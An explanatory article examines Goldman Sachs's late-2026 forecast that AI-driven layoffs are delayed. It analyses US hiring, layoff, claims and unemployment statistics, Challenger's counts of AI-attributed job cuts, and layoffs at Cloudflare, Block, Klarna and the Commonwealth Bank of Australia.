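# Goldman Sachs's Forecast That AI Layoffs Are Delayed

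## What Goldman Sachs said in November 2026

On November 15, 2026, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs published their outlook for the US economy in 2027, part of which dealt with artificial intelligence and jobs. At the start of 2026, many people had feared that companies would begin mass layoffs as AI took over office work, but this had not happened. The economists expected the job market to stay much the same for one more year, and AI to have a larger effect after that.

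*The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an article in the business magazine Fortune, quotes Goldman Sachs's economists as writing that the layoff rate had "remained historically low" despite fears of AI layoffs. They called the current labor market a "slightly softer low-hire, low-fire form of full employment" and expected it to stay that way for a year "before AI displacement begins to have a larger impact in subsequent years."

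Full employment means that unemployment is about as low as it can go without pushing up inflation, though some people who want jobs still don't have them. In a low-hire, low-fire market, employers take on few new workers and lay off few existing ones, so most people with jobs are secure but those looking for work have a hard time. Jerome Powell used the phrase "low-hire, low-fire" in September 2025 as chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. He said that graduates, young people and minorities were struggling to find work, The American Bazaar (2025) reported.

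The word "delayed" comes from Fortune's headline. The sentences that Lichtenberg quoted contain neither that word nor a forecast of a layoff wave. A "larger impact" from displacement could mean mass layoffs in 2028, or a slow rise that takes until the late 2030s. The nearest thing to a date is in a Chinese digest of a Bloomberg story. 凤凰网's *华尔街集体预警* (2026) reports that David Mericle, Goldman's chief US economist, expects the bigger shock to the job market in 2028 at the earliest, without giving a latest date.

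Goldman's research department writes for the bank's clients, who mostly want to know what growth, inflation and interest rates will do over the next year or so. The outlook gives them specific forecasts, including US output growth of 2.4% in 2027, which Goldman describes as above the consensus of forecasters, and no recession. The bank's separate global outlook, published a few days earlier, has the same US figure, according to 东方财富网's *高盛2027年经济展望* (2026). In the global outlook, Goldman's economists judged that the risks leaned toward slower growth, and EconoTimes' *Goldman Sees Global Economic Growth Reaching 2.8% in 2027* (2026) lists disappointing AI investment among the dangers they named. The sentence about AI displacement concerns later years, for which the outlook gives no comparable numbers.

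### Layoffs, displacement and unemployment

Much of the argument over AI and jobs comes from people confusing different measures. The US Labor Department surveys employers every month about hiring and departures. The hires rate is the month's hires as a share of total employment, and it was 3.4% in September 2026. The layoff rate, which is the same calculation for layoffs and discharges, was 1%. Separations include layoffs and all other departures, such as quits and retirements. Initial claims are new applications for unemployment benefits. Officials count them weekly, so they are the earliest sign of trouble. In early November there were about 200,000 a week, close to record lows.

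The unemployment rate comes from a survey of households. It is the share of the labor force that has no job and is looking for one, so it leaves out people who have given up looking. The Miami Herald noted that the rate dipped to 4.2% in June 2026 mostly because 507,000 people had stopped looking for work.

AI exposure is something else again: the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Displacement means that a worker actually loses a present job to technology, even if the worker soon finds another. The gap between these ideas shows in the bank's own figures from the spring, in Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026). AI could automate tasks that fill 25% of US work hours. Joseph Briggs, who co-leads the bank's global economics team, expected it to displace 6% to 7% of workers over about ten years. And if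 the change took the full decade, it would add 0.6 percentage points to the unemployment rate. (Briggs has since raised the displacement estimate to as much as 9%.)

Goldman's economists say of their own estimates that the change in unemployment understates the number of workers displaced, because some quickly find new jobs and others leave the labor force, according to the Chinese financial journalist 赵 in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰*. Suppose Carla handles billing disputes for an insurer in Ohio. In March the insurer moves most of the disputes to an AI system and lets her go. The employer survey records one layoff, the state receives one initial claim for unemployment benefits, and she counts as unemployed if the household survey reaches her in April. In June a hospital hires her to schedule appointments at lower pay. She is no longer unemployed and the national rate is back where it was,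 but AI has still displaced her, since the billing job no longer exists. If she had instead retired at 61 without looking for work, she would never have counted as unemployed.

If Carla instead quits in January to move to Oregon, and the insurer never fills her post because the new system is running, there is no layoff and no claim. On a strict definition there is no displacement either, because she left by choice. The person who loses is someone who would have got the job and has no way of knowing it. Goldman counts this kind of loss separately. In October Briggs put the drag on employment from slower hiring at 3%, on top of the displaced workers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*).

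The faster displacement happens, the more it raises the unemployment rate. A rough calculation, which is not Goldman's method, shows why. Displacing 6.5% of workers over ten years means 0.65% a year. If each of them spends about eleven months out of work, roughly 0.6% of workers are unemployed for this reason at any time, which matches the bank's March figure. If the same displacement happened over two years, it would add close to 3 percentage points, raising unemployment from 4.2% to about 7%, which would feel like a serious recession. Briggs made the same point in March, warning that the effects would be "much larger" if the transition came early. Whether the delay forecast in November is fairly benign therefore depends on how gradually displacement happens afterward.

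### The fear of early 2026

The best-known prediction behind the fear came in May 2025, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that within one to five years AI might eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise the unemployment rate to between 10% and 20%, as Lichtenberg recalled in November. Axios' *The U.S. economy is slowing, but AI might stem the tide* (2025) reported that by December fears of sweeping job loss were "driving mass anxiety". In its outlook for 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, treated AI job cuts as a drag on the whole economy, since people who fear for their jobs spend less.

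Goldman's economists were worried too, but about more specific things. *US GDP Growth Is Projected to Outperform Economist Forecasts in 2026* (2026), published on the bank's website on January 15, reported that companies were increasingly discussing layoffs and seemed eager to use AI to cut labor costs. Mericle called the labor market the most uncertain part of the outlook for the year ahead. Underlying job growth was about 11,000 a month, while the economy needed somewhat under 70,000 to keep unemployment steady. The team's central forecast was that unemployment would settle at 4.5%, but Mericle thought "jobless growth", with output rising and employment hardly changing, was a plausible alternative.

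In January, Mericle mainly feared a hiring freeze. AI did not seem to have caused much of the slowdown in job growth up to then, but employers might start to hold back from hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon. Carla's unfilled post is an example, and the same could happen across the economy without any dramatic announcement. By March, Briggs was calling AI the "big story" of 2026 in the labor market and warning that some job losses might come sooner than forecast.

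Concern about imminent displacement peaked that spring; Briggs wrote in October that it had reached "a fever pitch" and then cooled. On May 19 Fortune published *The U.S. labor market is healthier now than when ChatGPT launched* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a headline that gave Goldman's view of the previous three and a half years. Fortune also reported that month that Amodei had changed his position and now invoked the Jevons paradox: when something becomes cheaper to use, people may use so much more of it that total demand rises. On this account, if AI does 90% of a job, people will crowd into the remaining 10%. Johnson wrote in *AI Was Supposed to Take Your Job. What Happened?* that by September some of the most vocal predictors of job loss had walked back their claims. Johnson argued that the story of AI job loss had suited companies and investors, and that people had cited layoffs as proof of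 it even where AI had little to do with them.

Goldman also tracked announcements of AI-related layoffs and press coverage of AI job loss. According to 赵's account of the bank's October note, by late October the announcements had fallen far below their peak and coverage was back to its level at the start of the year. Neither is a good measure of displacement, because companies choose what to announce and what to blame, and newspapers follow them. The jobs data are better evidence that the alarm was premature. Unemployment in June was below the 4.5% in Goldman's forecast, though partly because some people had stopped looking for work. But Amodei's five years run until May 2030, so a quiet 2026 counts against the early end of his prediction and is little evidence about the rest.

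### Three ways to read a quiet year

Goldman expects displacement to come later, for two reasons that imply different timing. The first is that firms are adopting AI slowly. In March, Briggs used a base case in which wide adoption takes about ten years, so most of the effect would still lie ahead even if the economy stayed healthy. The second is the business cycle. Mericle and a colleague, Pierfrancesco Mei, argued in October 2025 that the full consequences might stay hidden until a recession, and Briggs reached a similar conclusion a year later. A precedent is the recovery after the dot-com bust of 2001, when output rebounded before employment did (Fortune, 2025).

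These fit a little awkwardly with the November outlook, which forecasts no recession in 2027 but expects AI's effect to grow soon afterwards. The quoted sentences do not make clear whether the economists think adoption alone could increase the effect or consider a downturn likely at some point after 2027. The wording also makes the forecast hard to disprove. A surge of AI layoffs in 2027 would prove it wrong, but the lack of one in 2028 would not, because "subsequent years" extends beyond 2028.

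A second interpretation is that AI's effect on layoffs will stay small rather than arrive late. Michael Feroli, chief economist at the rival bank JPMorgan, sees almost no evidence that AI is to blame for mass layoffs, according to 财联社's *AI热潮今年已见顶？* (2026). He adds that the belief that AI eliminates jobs may itself weaken workers in pay negotiations and leave more of the money with their employers. Others doubt that capable AI must replace office workers. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects the work of checking and supervising AI to grow as it takes over tasks, and the political writer Richard Hanania thinks managers keep employees for reasons that have little to do with output.

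A forecast that AI layoffs will come later is closer than it looks to a forecast that they will be small. Goldman's central estimate in March was an extra 0.6 points of unemployment spread over a decade, which is a small effect by most standards. In September, Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (2026) gave clients a similar picture, describing a "multi-decade structural shift rather than an overnight revolution". Someone could accept the November forecast in full and still expect no wave of layoffs. The two readings differ on what happens in a bad year, when employers under pressure might make a decade's worth of cuts at once.

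The remaining possibility is that AI is already displacing workers, mostly through jobs that employers no longer fill, and that layoffs are the wrong number to watch. Some of the evidence for this also comes from Goldman. PYMNTS's *Goldman Finds Entry-Level Workers More Vulnerable to AI Displacement* quotes an August report in which the bank's researchers found that AI's drag on hiring was "clearly visible" in employment data and stronger for entry-level workers, though "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". Elsie Peng, another economist at the bank, found that employment was falling in occupations where AI tends to replace people and rising in those where it helps them, with a modest net loss overall, according to Goldman Sachs. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026), published within three weeks of the November outlook, quoted Goldman's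 Sarah Dong as finding that the impact had become "increasingly visible in recent months" in fields such as marketing, graphic design and customer service.

None of that directly contradicts the outlook, since a "larger impact" later allows for a smaller one now. But it does mean that "the wave never arrived" applies only to layoffs. Weak hiring is hard to attribute to AI because there have been other reasons for it. Briggs blamed the slowdown in job growth in late 2025 on uncertainty over tariffs and a steep fall in immigration. An employer who leaves a post empty because of tariffs has the same effect on the national hires rate as one who leaves it empty while waiting for AI.

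## US hiring and layoff statistics in 2026

When Goldman Sachs published its outlook in mid-November 2026, the newest official figures on job turnover were for September. US employers hired 5.4 million people that month, or 3.4% of total employment, and laid off or discharged 1.6 million, or 1%. New claims for unemployment benefits were about 195,000 a week. Later figures look similar, apart from a strange jobs report for November.

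The October turnover figures came out on December 1. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026), hires fell by 104,000 to 5.365 million, too small a change to move the hires rate. These figures imply that officials had revised September's count up to almost 5.5 million. ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026) reported that layoffs and quits also fell. Job openings were the highest since May 2024.

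Layoffs were higher a year earlier, with a first estimate of 1.9 million for October 2025 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2025). They had dropped to 1.6 million by January, according to the bureau's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), and the bureau later put them at 1.8 million for June. Trading Economics' *US Job Openings Rise Modestly in October* recorded one very bad month for hiring, February.

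| Month | Job openings (millions) | Hires (millions) | Layoffs and discharges (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 7.7 | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| January 2026 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| February 2026 | 6.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| June 2026 | 7.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| September 2026 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 1.6 |
| October 2026 | 7.7 | 5.4 | below September |

Monthly layoffs fell by roughly 300,000 in a year when many people expected AI to increase them. Officials revise these estimates, so the true fall may be somewhat larger or smaller, but there is no sign of a rise.

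New claims for unemployment benefits are also low. In the last week of November 181,000 people filed, the fewest since May 1969, according to ABC News' *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969* (2026). The four-week average was 194,000, and no week of 2026 had gone above 230,000. Thomas Simons, an economist at the financial firm Jefferies, called the 181,000 "difficult to trust", because seasonal adjustment is unreliable around Thanksgiving. But the four-week average smooths out much of that distortion, and *Jobless claims fall to multidecade low* (Brown, 2026) shows that it has fallen from 250,750 in June 2023, the highest it has been since the start of 2022. Claims were lower in some weeks of the 1960s, but the country then had fewer than half as many payroll jobs, so claims are far lower now relative to employment.

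The November jobs report, published on December 4, is harder to interpret. Payrolls shrank by 6,000 when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, Rainey reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). Officials also cut their earlier counts for September and October by a combined 78,000 jobs. The revision lowered September's gain from 60,000 to 3,000, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026).

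November's loss of 6,000 jobs is well within the margin of error. The October edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) puts the threshold for a statistically significant monthly change at about 122,000 jobs, so the November estimate does not rule out the gain of 90,000 that analysts had expected. Averages over many months are more informative. Before the November report, ABC News put job growth at 86,000 a month for 2026, compared with 9,700 in 2025. Including November and the revisions lowers the 2026 average to about 70,000.

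Unemployment was 4.0% in November, down from the 4.4% that the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported for December 2025. But, as in June, the rate fell partly because the labor force shrank, by about 178,000 in November and by a million over the year. Average hourly pay rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, so it bought less than it had a year before.

Economists disagreed about how strong the report was. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, a research firm, called it "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wants a job has one. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, called it "shockingly weak" because few industries were hiring and wage growth was at its lowest in more than five years.

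### How officials count hires, layoffs and claims

The hires and layoff rates come from a monthly survey of about 21,000 workplaces. The bureau asks each one how many people it hired that month, and how many quit, were laid off or discharged, or left for other reasons such as retirement. It also asks how many jobs were open on the last business day. Statisticians then scale the answers up to all employers outside farming. "Layoffs and discharges" includes people fired for poor work and seasonal workers whose season ended. Most of the 1.6 million layoffs and discharges a month are ordinary turnover, and the total comes to around 19 million a year even when the economy is healthy.

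A workplace reports only the people on its own payroll. If Carla, the billing clerk at the Ohio insurer, had come through a staffing agency, the insurer would report nothing when it ended her assignment, and the agency would report a layoff only if it dropped her too. If she were a self-employed contractor, nobody would report anything. The layoff figures therefore miss some work lost to AI, such as when a company replaces its freelance copywriters with a chatbot. They can also miss buyouts, since a worker who accepts one may count as a quit or a retirement.

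Initial claims are a full count, not a sample. State agencies tally every new application for unemployment benefits, and the Labor Department adds up the state totals, adjusts for the season and publishes the result within days. But many people who lose work never apply. Freelancers, new graduates and people who quit usually don't qualify. In many states severance pay delays or reduces benefits, so an office worker with six months' severance may not file until it runs out, or may find a job first and never file. The bureau's payroll survey has a similar delay, because it counts people as employed while they are drawing ongoing severance pay. Professionals, whose jobs many expect AI to take, are more likely than most laid-off workers to get severance.

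Marketplace's *Do low jobless claims tell an accurate story anymore?* (2026) quotes Michele Evermore of the National Employment Law Project, a worker advocacy group, as saying that unemployment insurance covers "far fewer people than it ever has historically". Lower coverage is a good reason to distrust comparisons with 1969, but it does much less to explain why claims fell during 2026, unless coverage also dropped a lot within the year. The turnover survey, which doesn't depend on benefits, also shows few layoffs.

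The household survey behind the unemployment rate includes people who have never found a first job, while the turnover survey and the claims data do not. Every month, interviewers ask roughly 60,000 households who is working and who has looked for work in the past four weeks, whether or not they receive benefits. The bureau then groups unemployed people by whether they lost a job, left one, returned to the labor force, or are looking for their first job.

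### How unemployment can rise without more layoffs

A hypothetical town has a labor force of 10,000, of whom 400 are unemployed. Each month employers lay off 100 people, 50 workers retire, and 50 young people leave school and start looking for work. Employers hire 150 of the unemployed to replace the workers who were laid off or retired. Layoffs and new job seekers add 150 people to the unemployed each month and hiring removes 150, so the unemployment rate stays at 4%.

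Suppose employers decide to leave ten posts empty each month when people retire. They still lay off 100 people a month but hire only 140, so unemployment rises by ten a month. After a year, 520 people are out of work, a rate of 5.2%, but the layoff rate and jobless claims haven't changed. If employers prefer applicants with experience, most of the extra 120 unemployed people could be school leavers who have never had a job.

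Even then, the unemployment rate need not rise. Suppose employers still hire 140 people a month, but only 40 people a month start looking for work, perhaps because fewer immigrants arrive. The number of unemployed people stays at 400. After a year the town has 120 fewer jobs, yet its unemployment rate is still about 4%. The figures would be the same if 50 people a month started looking and ten others became discouraged and gave up, so they don't show whether fewer workers arrived or some stopped looking.

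In 2026, US unemployment appears to be holding steady while the number of workers falls. Unemployment did rise slightly in late 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that the number of unemployed people who had returned to the labor force rose by 293,000 in the November 2025 survey, while the number who had lost jobs rose by only 34,000, well within the margin of error. Most of the increase would therefore not have appeared in layoff figures.

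By October 2026, about 3.2 million of the 7.1 million unemployed had lost a job or finished a temporary one. Another 2.3 million had returned to the labor force, and nearly 0.8 million were looking for their first job. So more than 40% of the unemployed had come from outside the labor force, and layoff figures don't include them.

The number of first-time job seekers was 765,000 in November 2025 and 778,000 in October 2026, a difference too small for the survey to distinguish from no change. The number should have jumped if employers across the economy had stopped hiring beginners, so this is evidence against a national collapse in entry-level hiring. The evidence is mild because the count misses graduates who wanted to be analysts but took café jobs, and those who went back to school. Studies that follow young workers in occupations exposed to AI are a better test.

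### Explanations that do not involve AI

In an August 2025 speech at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, a month before he called the job market low-hire, low-fire, Powell described a "curious kind of balance" in which the supply of workers and the demand for them were both slowing sharply. Most explanations that don't involve AI concern either supply or demand.

The main supply-side explanation is lower immigration. If fewer people arrive, the economy needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment steady. In December 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Economy added 64,000 jobs in November* cited a Federal Reserve estimate that this required roughly 112,000 new jobs a month. Even Mericle's lower January estimate, somewhat under 70,000, now looks too high for 2026, because employers added an average of only 48,000 jobs a month in the year before October and unemployment still drifted down.

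Immigration's role in this is less clear than people often assume. The labor force shrank by almost a million between August 2025 and August 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, even though the bureau's count of the adult population grew by 1.4 million. The labor force shrank because the share of adults working or looking for work fell from 62.3% to 61.6%. Retirement probably explains much of this decline. Fewer immigrants could also be part of it, since immigrants are more likely than other adults to be in the labor force. The population count may also not yet reflect a sharp drop in arrivals, because it relies on projections that the bureau updates only once a year.

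Discouragement seems to be a smaller factor. The number of people who want a job but aren't looking for one was 6.1 million in November 2025, according to Hunt Scanlon's *Unemployment Rises to Four-Year High*, and 6.0 million in October 2026. If a million people had become discouraged and stopped looking, this number should have risen.

Wages are the best evidence that labor supply isn't the only factor. Pay usually rises faster when employers want more workers and few are available. Weinberg argued that demand for labor is pressing against a shrinking labor force, but pay growth slowed to 3% in November and is below inflation. It seems more likely that demand for workers has also been weak, and that the shrinking labor force has kept this from raising unemployment.

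Interest rates and tariffs are the usual explanations for weak demand for workers. The Associated Press, in reports for ABC News, attributed the near-halt in job growth in 2025 to high rates and to uncertainty over President Trump's trade policy, which Briggs had also blamed. This would plausibly freeze hiring without causing many layoffs. A manager who doesn't know what imported parts will cost next spring can leave a post empty for six months at little cost, whereas replacing a fired worker is expensive.

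The timing fits 2025 better than 2026. Manufacturers, which are among the employers most exposed to tariffs, have added 101,000 jobs since December 2025, partly because of investment in AI. Interest rates are still high, and Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026) reported that economists expected another increase even after the November losses. But the economy grew at an annual pace of 4.3% from July through September, which would be unlikely if high rates were sharply reducing overall demand. They may still be holding back particular industries, such as housing.

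Another explanation is the labor shortage during the pandemic. In March 2022, openings reached 7.5% of all jobs, filled and unfilled, compared with 4.6% in October 2026 (Irwin, 2026, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*). Employers who spent months trying to fill posts that year may have kept workers they would once have let go, to avoid being short-staffed again. Economists call this labor hoarding, and the reasons for it also apply to AI.

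Labor hoarding fits 2025 fairly well, when job growth almost stopped and layoffs stayed moderate. The evidence for it is weaker in 2026. Firms that keep more workers than they need usually cut hours, and output per worker falls. But the average workweek rose slightly, from 34.2 hours in October 2025 to 34.4 in October 2026, while output grew much faster than employment. The number of people working part time because they couldn't get full-time work fell from 5.5 million in November 2025 to 4.8 million in October 2026. Some employers are no doubt still hoarding labor, but most retained workers appear to be busy.

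Workers' reluctance to quit may also explain part of the low hiring. Hartman (2026), in *A frozen job market means nobody's getting laid off*, reported economists' view that people are too nervous to leave for something better, so employers have fewer posts to fill. A large share of hiring just replaces people who left, so when one person stays put, the moves that would have followed don't happen either. This plausibly explains how a hiring freeze continues once something else has started it, but not why openings rose to a two-year high in October while hires slipped, or why openings outnumbered unemployed people that month. More than a quarter of the unemployed had been looking for work for at least six months.

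None of Goldman's economists has treated these explanations as ruling out AI, and Mericle feared in January that a hiring freeze caused by AI would come on top of them. The bank describes the current market as a form of full employment, which is closer to Weinberg's reading than to Long's.

### Looking for AI in national totals

With 1.6 million layoffs a month, only a large AI effect would stand out. Goldman's predicted displacement, spread evenly over ten years, would be around 100,000 people a month. The monthly layoff total moved by more than that between January and June, a change no one has tied to AI. The official figures therefore rule out a wave of mass layoffs in 2026, at least through ordinary layoffs of employers' own staff, but not the gradual displacement in Goldman's central forecast.

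The layoff totals and the hires rate also combine every cause, so neither shows the effect of AI alone. If AI caused 80,000 layoffs in October while a stronger economy prevented 100,000 others, the layoff count would fall, and nobody could tell from it that AI had caused any.

Output grew at a 4.3% rate in the third quarter while employers were adding about 70,000 jobs a month. AI may have contributed by making workers more productive, but much of the growth came from the boom in AI investment. Building data centers raises output right away, whether or not the AI that runs in them ever replaces workers. Andrew Husby, an economist at the bank BNP Paribas, sees a "new normal" of slow job growth in which productivity accounts for more of the growth in output. This resembles the "jobless growth" that Mericle considered plausible in January, although he worried that unemployment would rise, and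 it has fallen.

The totals are mixed by industry. The information industry, which includes publishing, broadcasting and data processing, lost 23,000 jobs in August, after losing about 8,000 a month over the previous year. One would expect AI to cut jobs early in this kind of industry. But professional and business services, which includes law, accounting and consulting, has gained 269,000 jobs since October 2025. Irwin found that finance and professional services led the rise in job openings in October, and described them as vulnerable to AI. Openings don't always lead to hires, and professional and business services also includes security guards and trash collectors. Still, growth in this category would be surprising if AI were already eliminating office jobs on a large scale.

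The low layoff totals for 2026 are consistent with both a forecast of AI layoffs in 2028 and a forecast of none at all, so they can't show which is right. They also give little warning of future layoffs. Employers' announcements of job cuts rose by 71% from October to November, according to Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026), though they remained well below 2025 levels. Because of notice periods and severance, many of the people affected wouldn't file an unemployment claim until 2027.

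## Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Official layoff figures don't record why people lost their jobs. To learn the reasons, economists and journalists mostly rely on two private counts based on what companies say when they announce cuts. Goldman Sachs keeps one. The other comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm that employers pay to help laid-off workers find new jobs.

Goldman counted 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, with only about 1,200 of them in October. The figures come from a note Dong and Briggs published at the start of December, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The count includes only job cuts that companies announced and said were due to AI. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, pointed out that the bank has not published its method,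 so it is unclear how it counts layoffs when a company gives AI as one of several reasons.

Challenger's method is better documented. The firm collects announcements by US employers and assigns each cut one reason, based on what the employer said. The categories can be very specific. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026) lists 2,500 cuts under "Cattle Shortage". AI has had its own category since 2023. If a company announces cuts spread over several years, the firm counts them all in the month of the announcement. Some of the people counted leave willingly, through early retirement offers.

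Through October, Challenger had linked about 193,000 cuts to AI, within 8% of Goldman's total. Their October figures are also close, at 1,265 and 1,200. Goldman and Challenger are probably counting many of the same announcements, so their agreement is not independent evidence that AI caused the cuts.

### The spring peak and the November jump

Challenger's monthly figures rose quickly in the spring and then fell sharply. The table's AI figures for January and February combined and for September were each calculated by subtracting one of the firm's running totals from another.

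| 2026 | Cuts blamed on AI | All announced cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January and February | 12,304 | 156,742 | 8% |
| March | 15,341 | 60,620 | 25% |
| April | 21,490 | 83,387 | 26% |
| May | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| June | 14,029 | 45,849 | 31% |
| July | 10,970 | 33,429 | 33% |
| August | 3,462 | 52,881 | 7% |
| September | 3,961 | 43,281 | 9% |
| October | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |

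AI was the most common reason for cuts from March through July. May had the most AI cuts of any month since the firm began tracking them, according to Fox Business' *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month* (2026). Technology companies were the main ones citing AI. By October the number of AI cuts had fallen by 97%.

Those October figures were the latest available when Goldman published its outlook in mid-November. Less than three weeks later, Challenger reported that companies had blamed AI for almost 21,000 job cuts in November. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said AI was "back in a big way", this time at insurers and makers of consumer products, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). Insurers announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons, more than in any other month on record. One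 of them, Allstate, cited AI as a factor.

The jump looks smaller if Procter & Gamble's planned cuts are spread over several years. In November the consumer products company announced that by 2030 it would employ 20% to 30% fewer people in product supply, partly because of AI. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 15,790 cuts in Ohio that month, compared with 1,380 a year earlier. Procter & Gamble is based in Ohio, and Challenger sometimes assigns cuts to a company's home state, so this plan probably accounts for most of the increase there. If 14,000 of November's AI cuts belong to Procter & Gamble and happen evenly over four years, they come to about 290 a month. The other 7,000 would still be more than the total for August, September or October, but less than the total for any month from March through July.

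A few large announcements had distorted the count before. In October 2025 employers blamed AI for 31,039 cuts, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *October Challenger Report* (2025), which was more than half of that year's AI total. In December the figure was 142. Faisal wondered whether the October 2026 count, about a quarter of Goldman's long-run average of 4,950 a month, showed a sharp slowdown or inconsistent counting. Challenger's figures point to a real slowdown in announcements, but the average doesn't reflect a typical month, because just over half of the AI cuts Challenger counted from 2023 through October 2026 came between March and July 2026.

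### AI cuts as a share of all layoffs

US employers lay off or discharge about 1.7 million people in a typical month. Announced job cuts that companies blamed on AI peaked in May at 38,579, equal to about 2.3% of that figure. In October they equaled less than 0.1%. From January through October they totaled 121,401, equal to 0.7% of the roughly 17 million layoffs in that period.

Employers lay off around 19 million people a year, or about 67 million over the 42 months that Goldman's tally covers. The 208,000 cuts that companies blamed on AI are 0.3% of that total.

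Most layoffs are never announced. Challenger counted 617,000 announced cuts from January through October, for all reasons, which is less than 4% of layoffs in those months. Big companies announce cuts because investors and reporters are watching, but a restaurant that lets two cooks go makes no announcement. AI's share of announced cuts this year, about 21%, is therefore not a reliable estimate of its share of all layoffs. Its share of unannounced layoffs is unknown but probably much lower, because so many of them are ordinary turnover in jobs such as construction and food service.

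Goldman's forecast implies that AI will displace about 100,000 people a month. From January through October, companies announced an average of about 12,000 job cuts a month that they blamed on AI. Even if AI caused all of those cuts, they amount to about an eighth of the pace the forecast implies.

Dong and Briggs also estimated that construction linked to data centers has added 319,000 jobs since 2022, beyond the normal trend in construction. That work ends when the buildings are finished, and few of the marketers who lost jobs will have moved into it. The 208,000 also leaves out most of the ways that jobs disappear, so subtracting it from the 319,000 doesn't show that AI has created jobs on balance.

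### Four companies

HR Dive names Cloudflare, Snap and Block among the companies that announced AI-driven layoffs in the first half of 2026. Cloudflare, which runs network infrastructure for websites, cut about 1,100 people in May, more than a fifth of its staff, while its revenue was growing by about a third a year. Its founders told employees that the company's use of AI had risen by more than 600% in three months and that they were reorganizing the company around AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

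Cloudflare's revenue was growing, so it probably didn't cut staff because customers were leaving. But the company had lost money every year since it went public, so it had an ordinary reason to reduce costs. The 600% figure measures how much employees used AI, not how much of their work AI could take over. Sales in the following months don't settle whether AI can do the laid-off employees' work either, because most customers pay by subscription and would take a while to notice worse service. A better test is whether the company can keep growing for several years without hiring people back into the same roles.

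Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, made a deeper cut. In February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that it would shrink from more than 10,000 employees to just under 6,000. Dorsey said AI tools let much smaller teams do more. Block's share price jumped. Like Cloudflare's revenue, Block's gross profit was growing at the time.

Block's layoffs are harder to attribute to automation alone, because the company hired so many people during the pandemic. It grew from fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019 to nearly 13,000 four years later, and Dorsey acknowledged having overhired. The business had also grown several times over since 2019, so running it with 6,000 people requires more output from each of them than before. AI may well be part of how Block manages that, but the company might have made a large cut anyway after hiring so quickly.

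Klarna, a Swedish payments company, cut jobs early and later partly reversed that decision. It stopped most hiring in 2023. In early 2024 it introduced a customer-service assistant built with OpenAI, and reported that the assistant handled two-thirds of customer chats in its first month, equal to the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna's staff fell from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 two years later, mostly because it didn't replace people who left. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began recruiting human agents again.

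Klarna reversed course and made people available to customers who need them, but it kept its AI assistant and continued to shrink. By late 2025, it said the assistant did the work of more than 850 agents. Its total headcount had fallen to around 3,000, while revenue was roughly double its 2022 level. People often cite Klarna as proof that replacing workers with AI fails, which overstates what happened.

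In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer phone calls. The bank said the system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The workers' union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank apologized, said its assessment had been wrong, and let the workers keep their jobs. The cut was tiny for a bank of that size, but the example is unusually clear because the AI had one task and outsiders could check whether it was doing it.

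Of the four companies, only the Commonwealth Bank linked particular jobs to a particular task and gave a number that the union could dispute. Klarna came close with its count of customer chats. The two American companies made much larger cuts and justified them with much broader statements, which outsiders cannot easily test.

### Crediting AI for other cuts

Critics call it "AI washing" when a company blames AI for layoffs it is making for other reasons. Blaming AI lets the company avoid admitting that it hired too many people or alarming investors with news of weak demand, and investors welcome the claim that AI is making it more efficient. CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* gives an extreme example of investors rewarding talk of AI: shares in the shoe company Allbirds rose by about 600% after it announced a move into AI.

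Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor-data firm Lightcast, told the trade publication Human Resources Director that the labor data don't show AI replacing workers "en masse" (*AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026). That is a good reason not to read companies' announcements as signs of a national wave. The announcements could still be true, since 121,000 AI layoffs in ten months would barely show up among 17 million layoffs overall.

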